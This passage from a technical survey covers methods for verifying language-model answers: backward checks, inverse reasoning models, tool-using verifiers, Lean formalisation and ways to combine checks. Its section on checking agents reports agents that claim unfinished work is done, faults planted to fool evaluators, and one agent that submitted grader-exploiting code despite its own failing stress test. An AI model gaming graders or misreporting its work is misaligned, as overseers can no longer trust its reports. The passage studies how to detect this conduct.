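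FOBAR's lead over the majority vote shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.3 as the models get stronger. With longer worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 scored 81.3% using the backward score alone and 83.2% using the majority vote. Self-Verification did worse than the majority vote for all three models in the table. Jiang and colleagues say FOBAR beats Self-Verification because it asks a simpler question and combines the backward score with the vote. The combination can't be the whole explanation, since FOBAR's backward score alone also beats Self-Verification.

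Choosing among sampled answers can't help when all of them are wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo's majority vote failed on 505 problems, and in 211 of those no sample had the right answer. The other 294 failures were avoidable because at least one sample was right, and FOBAR reduced them to 240. But it needed many more calls to the model. For a problem with four numbers and three distinct candidate answers, making eight attempts at each backward question takes 96 calls.

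Models also recover hidden numbers fairly often from wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues found that a correct answer only about doubled the recovery rate. One possible reason is that the model makes the same mistake in both directions. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem in which James buys 5 packs of beef weighing 4 pounds each, at $5.50 a pound, for a total of $110. Suppose a model forgets the weight and answers $27.50. If it forgets the weight again when checking, it recovers the 5 packs as 27.50 ÷ 5.50 and the price as 27.50 ÷ 5. Only hiding the 4 exposes the mistake, so this wrong answer could pass two of the three tests.

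A correct answer can also fail a backward check. Friday's 9 hours can't be recovered from the answer, and neither can any number lost to rounding. If 130 people need four 40-seat buses, the answer "four" is consistent with anything from 121 to 160 people. This matters less when a verifier ranks candidates, because an unrecoverable number usually gives none of them an advantage. But a verifier that rejects a solution after any failed recovery would reject correct ones. BiVerify and ProgCo, which use backward checks to guide revision, have to judge candidates individually.

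### When the backward question is harder

Recovering a hidden number can be easier or harder than solving the original problem. Hiding the 69 leaves a simple addition, but hiding the 5 packs of beef leaves an equation, 22x = 110. If the model is bad at recovering numbers, it may fail even when the answer being checked is correct.

In *Fill in the Blank*, Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) tested backward reasoning by replacing one number in each problem with a blank and giving models the correct final answer. On GSM8K, GPT-4 solved 92.8% of the original problems but recovered the missing number in 38.6%. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 58.4% to 10.8%, and Llama 2 70B from 37.0% to 6.8%. At GPT-4's rate, a verifier that tried once to recover the number and rejected the answer if it failed would reject 61% of correct answers.

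Much of the difficulty seems to be in setting up the algebra. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 36.1% when the model first rewrote the problem as a question about an unknown x, and to 48.7% when it also wrote a program that passed the equations to a solver. This suggests that the rewriting FOBAR removed is useful, though FOBAR's fixed question also uses an x.

Deb and colleagues also checked recovered numbers by putting them back into the problem and solving it forward, because the models were better in that direction. FOBAR instead uses the harder backward direction to check forward answers. This can still work for ranking answers if the model recovers numbers more often from correct answers than from wrong ones.

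*MetaMath* reports the same weakness in smaller models. Yu and colleagues built a test of 1,270 backward questions from GSM8K, and the existing 7-billion-parameter models they evaluated did much worse on it than on the original problems. Their own model, trained partly on backward questions, improved on both. Adding backward questions to the training data raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60.6% to 64.4%, although it also made the training set larger.

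All of these models are old, and newer tests suggest that the gap has narrowed. In *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) picked out 171 problems from standard test sets that they judged more efficient to solve backward. Qwen3-14B scored 96.4% on all of GSM8K and 92.4% on the GSM8K problems in this group. Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, fell from 44.4% to 11.4%. They also wrote 300 new questions, a third of which give the original answer and ask for one of the original conditions. Qwen3-14B scored 90.3% on the full set. Neither test repeats the 2023 one, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Qwen3-14B's drop is much smaller than GPT-4's.

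Other recent evidence is harder to interpret. *CogMath* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes recovering a hidden number among nine tests of whether a model has mastered a problem. GPT-4 answered 95.4% of GSM8K problems correctly and passed all nine tests on 67.1%, but that drop reflects the other eight tests as well.

When Liu, Li and colleagues examined the remaining failures on their 171 problems, they found no obvious calculation mistakes from larger commercial models such as GPT-5. Those models still missed possible cases, relied on unverified assumptions and ignored constraints. Substitution can catch an answer that violates a constraint, but it can't find a missing case. For example, substituting x = 5 into x² = 5x confirms that 5 is a solution but doesn't reveal that 0 is one too.

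### Scoring the reasoning, given the answer

A solver reads a problem P, writes its reasoning C and then gives an answer A. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a second model to produce the reasoning from the problem and the answer. As a verifier, this inverse model doesn't write anything. It reads a finished candidate and measures how probable the solver's reasoning is:

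s(P, C, A) = log q(C′ | P, A) / |C′|

Here q is the probability under the inverse model, C′ is the reasoning plus a marker for its end, and |C′| is its length in tokens. Dividing by the length stops long solutions from scoring badly just because they are long. A score of −0.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.82 per token. The calculation takes one pass over the text. It doesn't require the true answer, because A is the candidate's own answer.

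At first, Korman trained the inverse model only to imitate the reasoning in correct solutions, and it tended to ignore the answer. The likely reason is that the reasoning is much longer than the answer and dominates the training. Korman therefore added the penalty

max(0, m − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋))

where ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the average log-probabilities per token for correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, and m is 1. The penalty is zero once the correct solutions lead by at least m.

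Korman tested the verifier on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each method chose a correct solution, counting only problems where the 32 included both correct and incorrect ones.

| Method | Countdown | GSM8K |
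|---|---|---|
| Inverse model | 96.9 | 76.5 |
| Majority vote | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9 | 69.9 |
| Solver's own confidence | 75.7 | 63.1 |
| Random choice | 56.1 | 63.8 |

The Countdown result is impressive but of little practical use for verification. The answer is an arithmetic expression, so a program can check it by substitution, without error, by evaluating it and confirming that it uses the right numbers and reaches the target. On GSM8K, where a verifier would be useful, the inverse model's lead of about one point is small enough to be due to chance.

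The GSM8K average combines two opposite effects. The inverse model chose a correct solution more often than the majority vote did when correct solutions were in the minority (38.3% versus 19.3%), but less often when they were in the majority (92.7% versus 99.7%). Korman suggests that the inverse model helps less on GSM8K because a single number contains much less information about the solution than a full expression does.

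It isn't clear how much of the Countdown result comes from working backward, because Korman doesn't compare the inverse model with an ordinary trained verifier. The added penalty teaches the inverse model to separate correct from incorrect solutions, which is also what Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier to do in 2021. The training labels also depend only on final answers, so solutions that reach the right answer by luck count as correct.

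### Problems with little to check backward

A proof has no answer to substitute, because the problem already states the conclusion, and a yes-or-no answer offers very little to work back from. A verifier can still trace what a proof's conclusion depends on, but it then has to judge the same inferences as a forward check. Searching for a proof backward also seems to be harder for language models than searching forward. *LogicTree* (2025) reports that models working backward through logic puzzles drew individual inferences less accurately and needed more steps.

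An answer that is a single count is difficult to check backward for a similar reason. In the earlier counting problem, the condition applies to each triple of integers, so the verifier cannot substitute the candidate's total of 53,822 into it.

Hiding the 100 works in principle. The integers from 1 to 99 give 52,305 triples and those from 1 to 100 give 53,922, so no upper limit gives 53,822, and the answer must be wrong. But to find this out, the verifier has to solve the original counting problem for both limits. Having a program count the triples directly is simpler, but that means solving the problem a second time.

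## Giving calculations and facts to tools

A short program can go through all 161,700 triples of distinct integers from 1 to 100 and count those whose sum is divisible by 3. It returns 53,922, so the candidate's total of 53,822 is wrong. The verifier still has to write the program and work out what its output means for the candidate, and it can get either step wrong.

### The loop

The verifier writes some reasoning and then a block of code, which ends its turn. A separate program runs the code and adds the output to the text, and the verifier continues from there. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, write one round of this loop as

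(rₖ, cₖ) ~ J(x ⊕ sₖ₋₁),  oₖ = I(cₖ),  sₖ = sₖ₋₁ ⊕ rₖ ⊕ cₖ ⊕ oₖ

Here J is the verifier, x is the prompt with the problem and the candidate, I is the interpreter, sₖ is the record after round k, and ⊕ joins pieces of text. The verifier writes the reasoning rₖ and the code cₖ, and the interpreter produces the output oₖ.

To check C(34,3) = 5,884, for example, the code needs only an import and the line `print(math.comb(34, 3))`, which outputs 5984. In the next round, the verifier just has to compare this output with the claimed value, which differs by one digit.

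AgentV-RL uses this loop in its validation stage. The code can import libraries and print results, but it can't use files, the network or operating-system commands. The prompt allows at most three calls per review.

The verifier decides when to call a tool, and it doesn't always do so when a call would help. In the published polynomial case, the backward agent had already expanded the product correctly by hand, and the Python call only confirmed the result. The published record of the ten-root case contains no tool calls. In that case, the forward agent made an algebra mistake and approved it, though one line of code could have exposed the error.

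### Which tool, and what its output counts for

Each kind of tool answers a different kind of question and leaves something for the verifier to judge.

| Tool | Typical use | What the verifier must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter | Recalculate C(34,3), or count every triple | Whether the program counts what the problem asks for |
| Algebra system, such as SymPy | Expand a product or solve an equation | Whether the equation describes the problem |
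| Constraint solver, such as Z3 | Look for values that meet a list of conditions | Whether the list is complete |
| Search engine | Find a passage that supports a fact | Whether the passage is reliable and relevant |
| Proof checker, such as Lean | Confirm that a formal proof is valid | Whether the formal statement means the same as the original |

BiVerify uses SymPy and Z3. Substituting x = 5 into x² = 5x shows that 5 is a solution, but not whether there are others. If asked for a solution other than 5, a constraint solver such as Z3 returns x = 0.

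*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) gives a language model a Python interpreter, a symbolic solver and a search engine, and lets it decide which to use and how often. The model used Python for 98.6% of its tool calls on competition mathematics, the symbolic solver for every call on a set of logic puzzles, and search for every call on a set of commonsense questions.

Verifiers also differ in how much weight they give a tool's output. In AgentV-RL, the model reads the output and then gives its own verdict, so it can still misread or ignore the result. VerifiAgent comes closer to letting the tool's output determine the verdict, because it solves the problem itself with tools and compares the result with the candidate. A fresh solution doesn't inherit the candidate's mistakes, but if it is wrong, the verifier may reject a correct candidate. Comparing only final answers would also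 accept a candidate that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, so VerifiAgent first checks that the candidate answers the whole question and that its reasoning has no gaps.

A tool's output can safely serve as the verdict only when the tool checks everything the problem requires. That is true of the Countdown puzzle but of few word problems.

### AgentV-RL with and without Python

Zhang, Fu and colleagues compared three verifiers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and Gaokao2023, a set of 385 problems from the Chinese university entrance exam. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each verifier chose a candidate with the right answer.

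| Verifier | MATH500, 32 candidates | 64 | 128 | Gaokao2023, 32 candidates | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.6 | 72.6 | 72.4 | 52.20 | 51.42 | 51.94 |
| AgentV-RL, no tools | 73.2 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 51.95 | 54.52 | 55.06 |
| AgentV-RL, Python | 73.8 | 76.2 | 79.0 | 54.54 | 55.06 | 57.40 |

On MATH500 with 128 candidates, the version without tools beats the base model by 5.0 points, and Python adds another 1.6. On Gaokao2023, the two gains are 3.1 and 2.3 points. The base model was not trained as a verifier, so the first gain probably comes from the training as well as the plan-and-check procedure.

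Python's contribution is small in absolute terms. With 128 candidates, it adds eight problems on MATH500 and nine on Gaokao2023, and with 64 candidates, it adds one and two. The exception to the general pattern is Gaokao2023 with 32 candidates, where the version without tools solved one problem fewer than the base model and Python added ten. Differences of one or two problems could easily be chance, but Python never lowers the score in the table, and its gain at 128 candidates is similar on both sets.

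Zhang, Fu and colleagues don't specify whether they trained the version without tools separately or took Python away from a verifier that had learned to use it. If they took it away, the comparison would favour Python, since the verifier had learned to rely on it.

The forward agent makes 0.9 tool calls per review on average, and the backward agent makes 0.7. The next table groups the calls by whether the final verdict was right.

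| | Correct verdict | Incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean calls | 1.60 | 1.34 |
| Median calls | 1 | 0 |
| Successful calls | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Python errors | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Over the limit | 2.1% | 2.0% |

A call counts as successful if the code runs and returns a result, whether or not the result is relevant. The success rates are almost the same in both columns, so crashing code can't explain many of the wrong verdicts.

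The median shows that at least half of the incorrect verdicts involved no code, and the mean of 1.34 implies that the others averaged at least about 2.7 calls. The verifier may therefore have reached some wrong verdicts because it didn't calculate when it needed to. Alternatively, these problems may have been hard to turn into code, in which case more calls wouldn't have helped.

### A correct computation of the wrong quantity

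Suppose a candidate solution to the counting problem misses the word "distinct", allows repeated integers, and gets 57,256. If the verifier makes the same mistake, it will write a program that also allows repeats and returns 57,256. The program runs without errors and correctly solves the wrong problem, so the verifier accepts the wrong answer with more confidence than before.

An interpreter removes arithmetic mistakes, but the main remaining problem is that the verifier chooses what to calculate after reading the candidate solution. A program that tests the candidate's equation is especially weak evidence, because the equation itself may be wrong.

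One of the AgentV-RL paper's cases shows how this could happen. Two runners, A and B, start together at O and run along a straight track, B three times as fast as A. An observer stands at P, with OP perpendicular to the track, and the problem is to find the largest possible angle APB. The candidate writes d for the length of OP and takes the distances from P to the runners after t seconds to be d − t and 3d − 3t. It then writes

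d² = (d − t)² + (3d − 3t)²

and concludes that d = t and the angle is 90°. The distances should be √(d² + t²) and √(d² + 9t²), and the largest angle is 30°.

A program would show that this candidate is wrong, since d = t makes the right side of its equation 0. But a candidate that solved the same equation correctly would pass that check, even though the equation has nothing to do with the problem. The verifier in the published case used no tools. It rejected the solution because it put the runners on a coordinate grid and worked out the distances itself.

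If the verifier wrote the check from the problem statement alone, before reading the candidate, it wouldn't pick up the candidate's misreading of the problem, though it could still make its own mistake in reading it.

### When running the code makes a difference

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, built a process reward model that writes an analysis of each step, then writes code to test the step, runs it, and gives a verdict. The score for step t is the probability of the word "Yes":

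r̂ₜ = r(Yes | sₜ, aₜ, v₁…vₜ₋₁, f₁…fₜ₋₁, vₜ, fₜ)

Here aₜ is the step, sₜ is the problem and the earlier steps, each v is a written analysis with its code, and each f is the output of that code. Without f, the formula would describe a generative verifier that judges one step at a time.

They tested the model on ProcessBench, where a verifier has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. The table gives average F1 for the 7-billion-parameter version, which averages eight reviews of each step. All five rows use the same trained model.

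| What the model produces before its verdict | F1 |
|---|---|
| Code, not run | 61.5 |
| Code, run | 66.5 |
| Written analysis only | 79.3 |
| Written analysis and code, not run | 79.9 |
| Written analysis and code, run | 80.5 |

Running the code adds 5.0 points when there is no written analysis, but only 0.6 when there is. The analysis apparently already finds most of what the code can find. This fits the AgentV-RL results, where the version without tools also had most of the gain.

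VerifiAgent shows a much larger effect. With GPT-4o as both solver and verifier, its verdicts on competition problems were right 85% of the time with tools and 75% without. About 69% of GPT-4o's solutions were correct, so a verifier that accepted everything would have scored 69%. The published precision and recall imply that the version without tools accepted roughly three-quarters of the wrong solutions, while the version with tools accepted about a third. However, the version with tools also rejected about 8% of correct solutions, compared with 2% for the version without them.

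One likely reason for the difference is the model. GenPRM starts from models trained to write long chains of reasoning, which can redo many calculations in text. GPT-4o writes much shorter chains, so the tools had more errors to catch. VerifiAgent also uses its tools to solve the whole problem, whereas GenPRM tests one step at a time.

Han and colleagues also compare VerifiAgent with three simpler verifiers, including a version of the hidden-number method, which scored 82%. That comparison is less reliable. The share of solutions that were correct, calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall, is a little over half for the simpler verifiers and about two-thirds for VerifiAgent. These shares should be the same if all the verifiers judged the same solutions.

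A model may also need training before a tool is useful to it. Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B access to Python, then trained it with reinforcement learning to produce a verifier, TIR-Judge. They tested it on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response to questions about mathematics, science, code and following instructions. The verifier either scored each response separately or compared the two directly. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which it preferred the correct response.

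| | All subjects, separate | All subjects, compared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 61.1 | 65.5 | 64.2 | 80.2 |
| Python, no training | 56.7 | 65.7 | 72.4 | 85.2 |
| TIR-Judge | 70.3 | 75.7 | 88.0 | 94.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that code execution without training brings negligible or negative gains. The averages support this, but code execution helped this model by 8.2 and 5.0 points in mathematics. Much of the average loss came from instruction-following questions, where accuracy with separate scores fell from 57.4% to 34.0%. The 4-billion-parameter version gained nothing in mathematics.

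In training, a correct verdict earned the full reward only if the output had the right format and the code ran without errors within three calls. Otherwise it earned a tenth as much. The share of code with syntax errors fell from 4.95% in the untrained model to 1.20% after training. The reward for error-free code is the same whether a calculation is relevant or pointless, so the verifier has to learn which calculations are relevant from the reward for correct verdicts.

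Xu and colleagues trained another copy on the same data with code execution disabled, to separate the effect of the tool from that of training. The copy with Python was more accurate on reasoning and following instructions but slightly worse on chat and safety. Larger models can judge mathematics well without the tool. A 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons only in text scored 95.4% on the same mathematics pairs.

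Code is clearly better at counting than a model working in text. One prompt asks for a letter written entirely in capitals that uses the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 Os in one response and 60 in the other, and found that the second wasn't entirely in capitals, so TIR-Judge chose the first. The untrained model, working in text, counted 23 and 20. It then said the response with 20 had more and chose that one.

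### Translating steps into a proof language

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each proof. If the kernel accepts it, the statement follows from its hypotheses and Lean's axioms, even if the proof looks implausible. For a formal statement, this gives an exact test of entailment, which a language model can only estimate.

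Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *HERMES*, use Lean to check the important steps of a solution while the solver is still writing it. The procedure for each step is:

1. A translation model writes the step as a Lean statement, without a proof, and Lean tests whether the statement is well formed.
2. A language model translates the statement back into ordinary language and compares it with the original step.
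3. If the two match, another model looks for a proof of the statement and, at the same time, a proof of its negation.
4. The solver receives one of three results: proved, disproved, or verification failed.

HERMES allows up to four attempts at the translation and four at the proof. It stores the steps that pass and adds the three most relevant ones to each new statement as hypotheses. A false claim such as C(34,3) = 5,884 would never enter the store, so later steps couldn't rely on it.

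"Verification failed" means that the translation didn't work, or that the system found neither a proof nor a disproof in the attempts allowed. A correct step can get this result because it is hard to prove. A verifier would reject good solutions if it treated the result as an error, and would accept unproved steps if it treated it as a pass. HERMES returns the result to the solver as a reason for caution.

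Ospanov and colleagues report that the accuracy of the solver's final answers rose by 23% on average across four sets of problems. This figure doesn't measure how often the check gives the right result for a step.

The kernel's guarantee covers only the formal statement. If the translation of the counting problem leaves out "distinct", Lean can still produce a valid proof that the answer is 57,256. *Construction-Verification* (2026) asks a language model to look for missing conditions such as "distinct" or "prime", variables of the wrong type, and goals that differ from the question. Types matter because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) treats compiling and being faithful to the original as separate requirements, because a well-formed statement can mean something different from the original.

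A missing hypothesis can also make a correct step fail. HERMES adds only three earlier results to each statement. If a step needs a fourth, the prover may find no proof, or may even find a valid counterexample to the incomplete statement it received.

The translator can also cause an error by correcting the candidate's answer. Given the candidate's total of 53,822, a capable model might notice the mistake and write 53,922 in the Lean statement. Lean would then prove the correct total, and the verifier would accept the wrong one. *Magenta* (2026) uses a separate judge to prevent this. Under its prompt, the judge must not solve the problem or correct the answer, and it must pass a faithful translation even if the answer is wrong. The judge is a language model, as is the one that compares the back-translation in HERMES, so the least reliable step in both systems is still a model's comparison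 of two texts.

*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label steps for training. Each line of a natural-language proof must describe exactly one step of a Lean proof, without mentioning Lean. If Lean accepts the proof and the description is faithful, the example counts as correct. If Lean rejects it because the mathematics is false, unjustified or incomplete, the first failing step counts as a reasoning error. *LeanPRM* repairs syntax mistakes in the Lean code separately, since they aren't mathematical errors.

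Formal and informal standards for a step can also differ. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that a step can be true but unusable in Lean, for instance because it refers to an object that the proof hasn't introduced. A human marker would often accept such a step.

### Programs and retrieved facts

Zhang, Fu and colleagues also tested AgentV-RL outside mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the verifier could run Python. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, it could search the web. In both tests, the verifier judged Qwen3-8B's solutions without seeing the right answers. The table shows the percentage of its verdicts that were correct.

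| Verifier | LiveCodeBench | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the base model) | 57.14 | 40.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.29 | 40.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 64.57 | 52.05 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 50.30 | 63.00 |
| AgentV-RL (4B) | 70.86 | 66.00 |

These figures aren't comparable with the MATH500 results, which measure whether the chosen candidate has the right answer. The base model's 40% on HotpotQA is worse than always giving the more common verdict, which would be right at least half the time. AgentV-RL's 66% is a large improvement, but not a high score.

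The HotpotQA test used 150 questions, too few for AgentV-RL's three-point lead over Mistral Small to mean much. The lead on LiveCodeBench is larger. Neither test included a version of AgentV-RL without tools, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from Python and search.

Search is a weaker check than calculation because it may return nothing useful or a page about a different person with the same name, while a calculator gives the same result every time. VerifiAgent, with GPT-4o and a search engine, judged 61% of its HotpotQA solutions correctly, compared with 56% for a plain prompt.

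### Checking what an agent did

An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files or looking up accounts. The evidence of its work is the final state of the files and data, and the record of its actions, called the trace. The agent also usually ends with a message that the task is done. A verifier that accepts that message as proof will approve work the agent did badly or never did.

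*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, which checks each claim against its source before the claim can support a verdict. Suppose a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies that it has updated the report. One model, the investigator, searches the state and the trace for evidence on each requirement. It finds that the saved report gives the total spent at Amazon as $1,147, while the account data in the trace gives $1,832.48.

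The investigator must submit each finding with its exact location. A program fetches the content at that location and checks any exact values in the finding against it. If the finding needs interpretation, a separate model judges it and is given only the finding and the passage it cites. A final check accepts the investigator's verdict only if the confirmed findings support it. Any requirement still undecided when the budget runs out counts as unmet.

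Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 100 personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 requirements that people had labelled as met or unmet. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON scored an F1 of 0.96 at finding unmet requirements, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, a verifier that inspects the final state but not the trace. The gap was wider for requirements about how the agent worked, where SAURON scored 0.97 and Gandalf 0.90. A verifier that read only the agent's reply scored 0.65 overall.

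In a second test, they planted faults in 637 tasks, including fabricated claims and shortcuts meant to fool an evaluator. SAURON caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the matching clean versions. Other verifiers did worse even with the full trace, so access to the evidence wasn't enough. But planted faults may be easier to find than the ones an agent makes itself.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work further. One model lists what the task requires. It sees only the task and basic information about the starting files, so the agent's account can't lead it to require less, such as only passing the tests that came with the task. Other models propose a way to test each requirement, run the test, and review the result. An ordinary program then combines the reviewed results into a verdict, so no model can simply declare a pass. A test that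 crashes or can't run never counts in the agent's favour.

They compared Agent-as-a-Verifier with a system that scores the text of the trace, using the same model for both. The test had 89 command-line tasks with five attempts each. In 36 tasks, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so the choice of attempt mattered. Agent-as-a-Verifier ranked a successful attempt first in 30 of these, compared with 24 for the text-scoring system. The text scores were hard to tell apart, with 77% of them between 0.45 and 0.55.

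The scoring rule may inflate Agent-as-a-Verifier's results, because a task counts as solved if any of the attempts tied for first succeeded. A system with five possible verdicts produces more ties than one with finely graded scores.

It failed on six tasks. In two, it approved a failed attempt because it had tested the work against files that the agent itself had changed, an error similar to computing the wrong quantity. In two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read one requirement too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive test, which in one case needed an image model that wasn't available.

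Sun and colleagues also ran the verifier while an agent was working, so that the agent could correct itself. With the verifier, the agent solved 11 of 12 FrontierMath problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. They ran each task only once with the verifier and once without it, and the verifier made the runs about ten times as long. In one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct value by about 10⁻¹⁵. Ordinary numerical calculation couldn't distinguish the two values, but the verifier found the mistake by analysing the formula.

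Official graders can also pass flawed work. One task asked for a fast program to find the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and its eigenvector, and the agent's program passed the official tests. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the returned vector failed the condition stated in the task. That matrix had entries near 10²³ alongside entries below 1, a combination few users would encounter. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the program exploited the grader. An accidental numerical bug would look much the same, but the agent submitted the program even though its own stress test had reported a similar failure.

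## Combining the two checks

Checking a candidate in both directions gives a verifier two results, which a rule must combine into one. The rule has to produce a score if the verifier is used to choose among candidates, or a decision to accept a single candidate or send it back if the verifier is used for revision.

### Four rules

Let f be the forward check's score and b the backward check's score, both between 0 and 1. The common rules are:

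- the average, (f + b)/2;
- the lower score, min(f, b);
- requiring both to pass, which accepts a candidate only if f and b both reach a threshold;
- a learned weight, wf + (1 − w)b, where a small trained network chooses w.

Requiring both to pass is the same as applying the threshold to the lower score.

AgentV-RL uses two of these rules. To choose among candidates, it averages the two agents' probabilities of "True". For revision, it accepts a solution only if both agents judge it correct. If either agent finds an error, the verifier runs once more to write suggestions for the solver. BiVerify also requires both checks to pass, and the candidate must not change between them.

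The choice of rule can change which candidate wins. Here are invented scores for two candidates:

| Candidate | Forward | Backward | Average | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Right | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Averaging the two scores ranks the wrong candidate first by 0.01, while using the lower score ranks the right one first by a wide margin. The answer "1 and 6" to √(x + 3) = x − 3 could get scores like those in the first row, because its algebra is valid but 1 fails when substituted. FOBAR's rule, which takes the square root of the product of the two scores, gives 0.74 and 0.76, so it also ranks the right candidate first.

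Ranking candidates by the lower of their two scores can also pick the wrong one. Suppose a right candidate gets 0.98 forward but only 0.60 backward, because the problem involves rounding and the verifier can't recover the original number. A wrong candidate that gets 0.65 from both checks would beat it on the lower score but lose to it on the average. The lower score is the better rule when a low result means that one check has found an error the other can't detect, while the average is better when low results are mostly noise.

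Zhang, Fu and colleagues consider averaging sufficient for selection and don't report a comparison with other rules. The choice of rule may matter less for their verifier than in the table, because the verifier writes a review before producing its score. After a model has written a review supporting a verdict, its score will often be close to 0 or 1. With such scores, both rules rank candidates that pass both checks above those that pass only one.

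### The arithmetic of requiring both

Suppose the forward check wrongly accepts 20% of bad solutions and the backward check wrongly accepts 15%. If their errors are independent, both checks accept 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of bad solutions. If their errors overlap as much as possible, the forward check accepts every bad solution that the backward check accepts. The joint rate is then 15%, so requiring both checks to pass catches no more bad solutions than the backward check alone.

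A verifier that requires solutions to pass both checks also rejects more good ones. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of good solutions and the errors are independent, a good solution passes both with probability 0.95² = 0.9025, so the verifier rejects 9.75% of them.

| How the errors relate | Bad solutions accepted | Good solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 10% |
| They are independent | 3% | 9.75% |
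| They overlap fully | 15% | 5% |

For cases in between, if the two checks wrongly accept bad solutions at rates p and q, the joint rate is

pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

where φ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when they are independent.

A two-direction verifier aims for the first row, where each check catches what the other misses. How close it comes depends on the flaw. For example, if the answer is right but the reasoning is bad, the forward check has to catch it.

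Errors also overlap when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose each check accepts 5% of one half of the bad solutions. For the other half, the forward check accepts 35% and the backward check 25%. The overall rates are still 20% and 15%. Even if the errors are independent within each half, both checks accept the same bad solution at a rate that averages 0.25% and 8.75%, which is 4.5% instead of 3%.

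### Why one model's errors overlap

In AgentV-RL, the two agents are the same model with different instructions, and they read the same problem and candidate. If the model overlooks a word in the problem, such as "distinct", when it checks forward, it is likely to overlook it when it checks backward too.

Even different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are substantially more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that two different kinds of judge make correlated errors, even with the vendors' more capable models.

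*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of nine models from seven families overlap. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

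Kohli converts the average correlation φ̄ among k judges into a number of effective votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

The nine models together have 2.2 effective votes. Two judges with the same correlation would have 1.4. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved.

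With a correlation of 0.39, the two checks in the earlier example would jointly accept 8.6% of bad solutions, nearly three times the rate if their errors were independent, and reject 7.9% of good ones. These figures are only an illustration, because Kohli's task wasn't mathematics and the judges were different models. Errors from two prompts to one model could overlap more. But they should overlap less if the backward check substitutes the answer into the problem and runs the calculation as code, because this is quite different from what a forward check does. Zhang, Fu and colleagues don't report how often their two agents accept the same wrong solution.

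More direct evidence on repeated checks with the same prompt comes from mathematics. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a model check a proof several times and rejected the proof if any check found a flaw. On a set of 300 Olympiad proofs, GPT-5-mini accepted 92.3% of the good ones in a single reading. If errors were independent across 12 readings, only about 38% of good proofs would pass all 12. But the 12 readings together had a balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of good proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs caught, of 0.87. A score that high requires at least three-quarters of the good proofs to pass, so the errors were not independent.

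The rejections therefore clustered on the same proofs, sometimes because those proofs contained real errors. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 proofs that human graders had rated good but GPT-5-mini had rejected. Ten contained critical errors that the graders had missed, six had minor errors, and in the other four the objection was nonsense. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a weaker model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense.

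Repeated checks still helped under this strict rule. In a more efficient version, the model reads the whole proof, then focuses on each half and then each quarter, stopping when it finds a flaw. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% (calculated from the reported scores) to 82%, but lowered the share of good proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%. Taking a majority vote over repeated readings barely helped, probably because the model finds a subtle flaw in only a few readings, so the proof still passes.

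None of these checks worked backward from the answer. If adding a backward check improves results, the improvement could therefore come from reading the reasoning a second time, in either direction.

### Reading the steps in both orders

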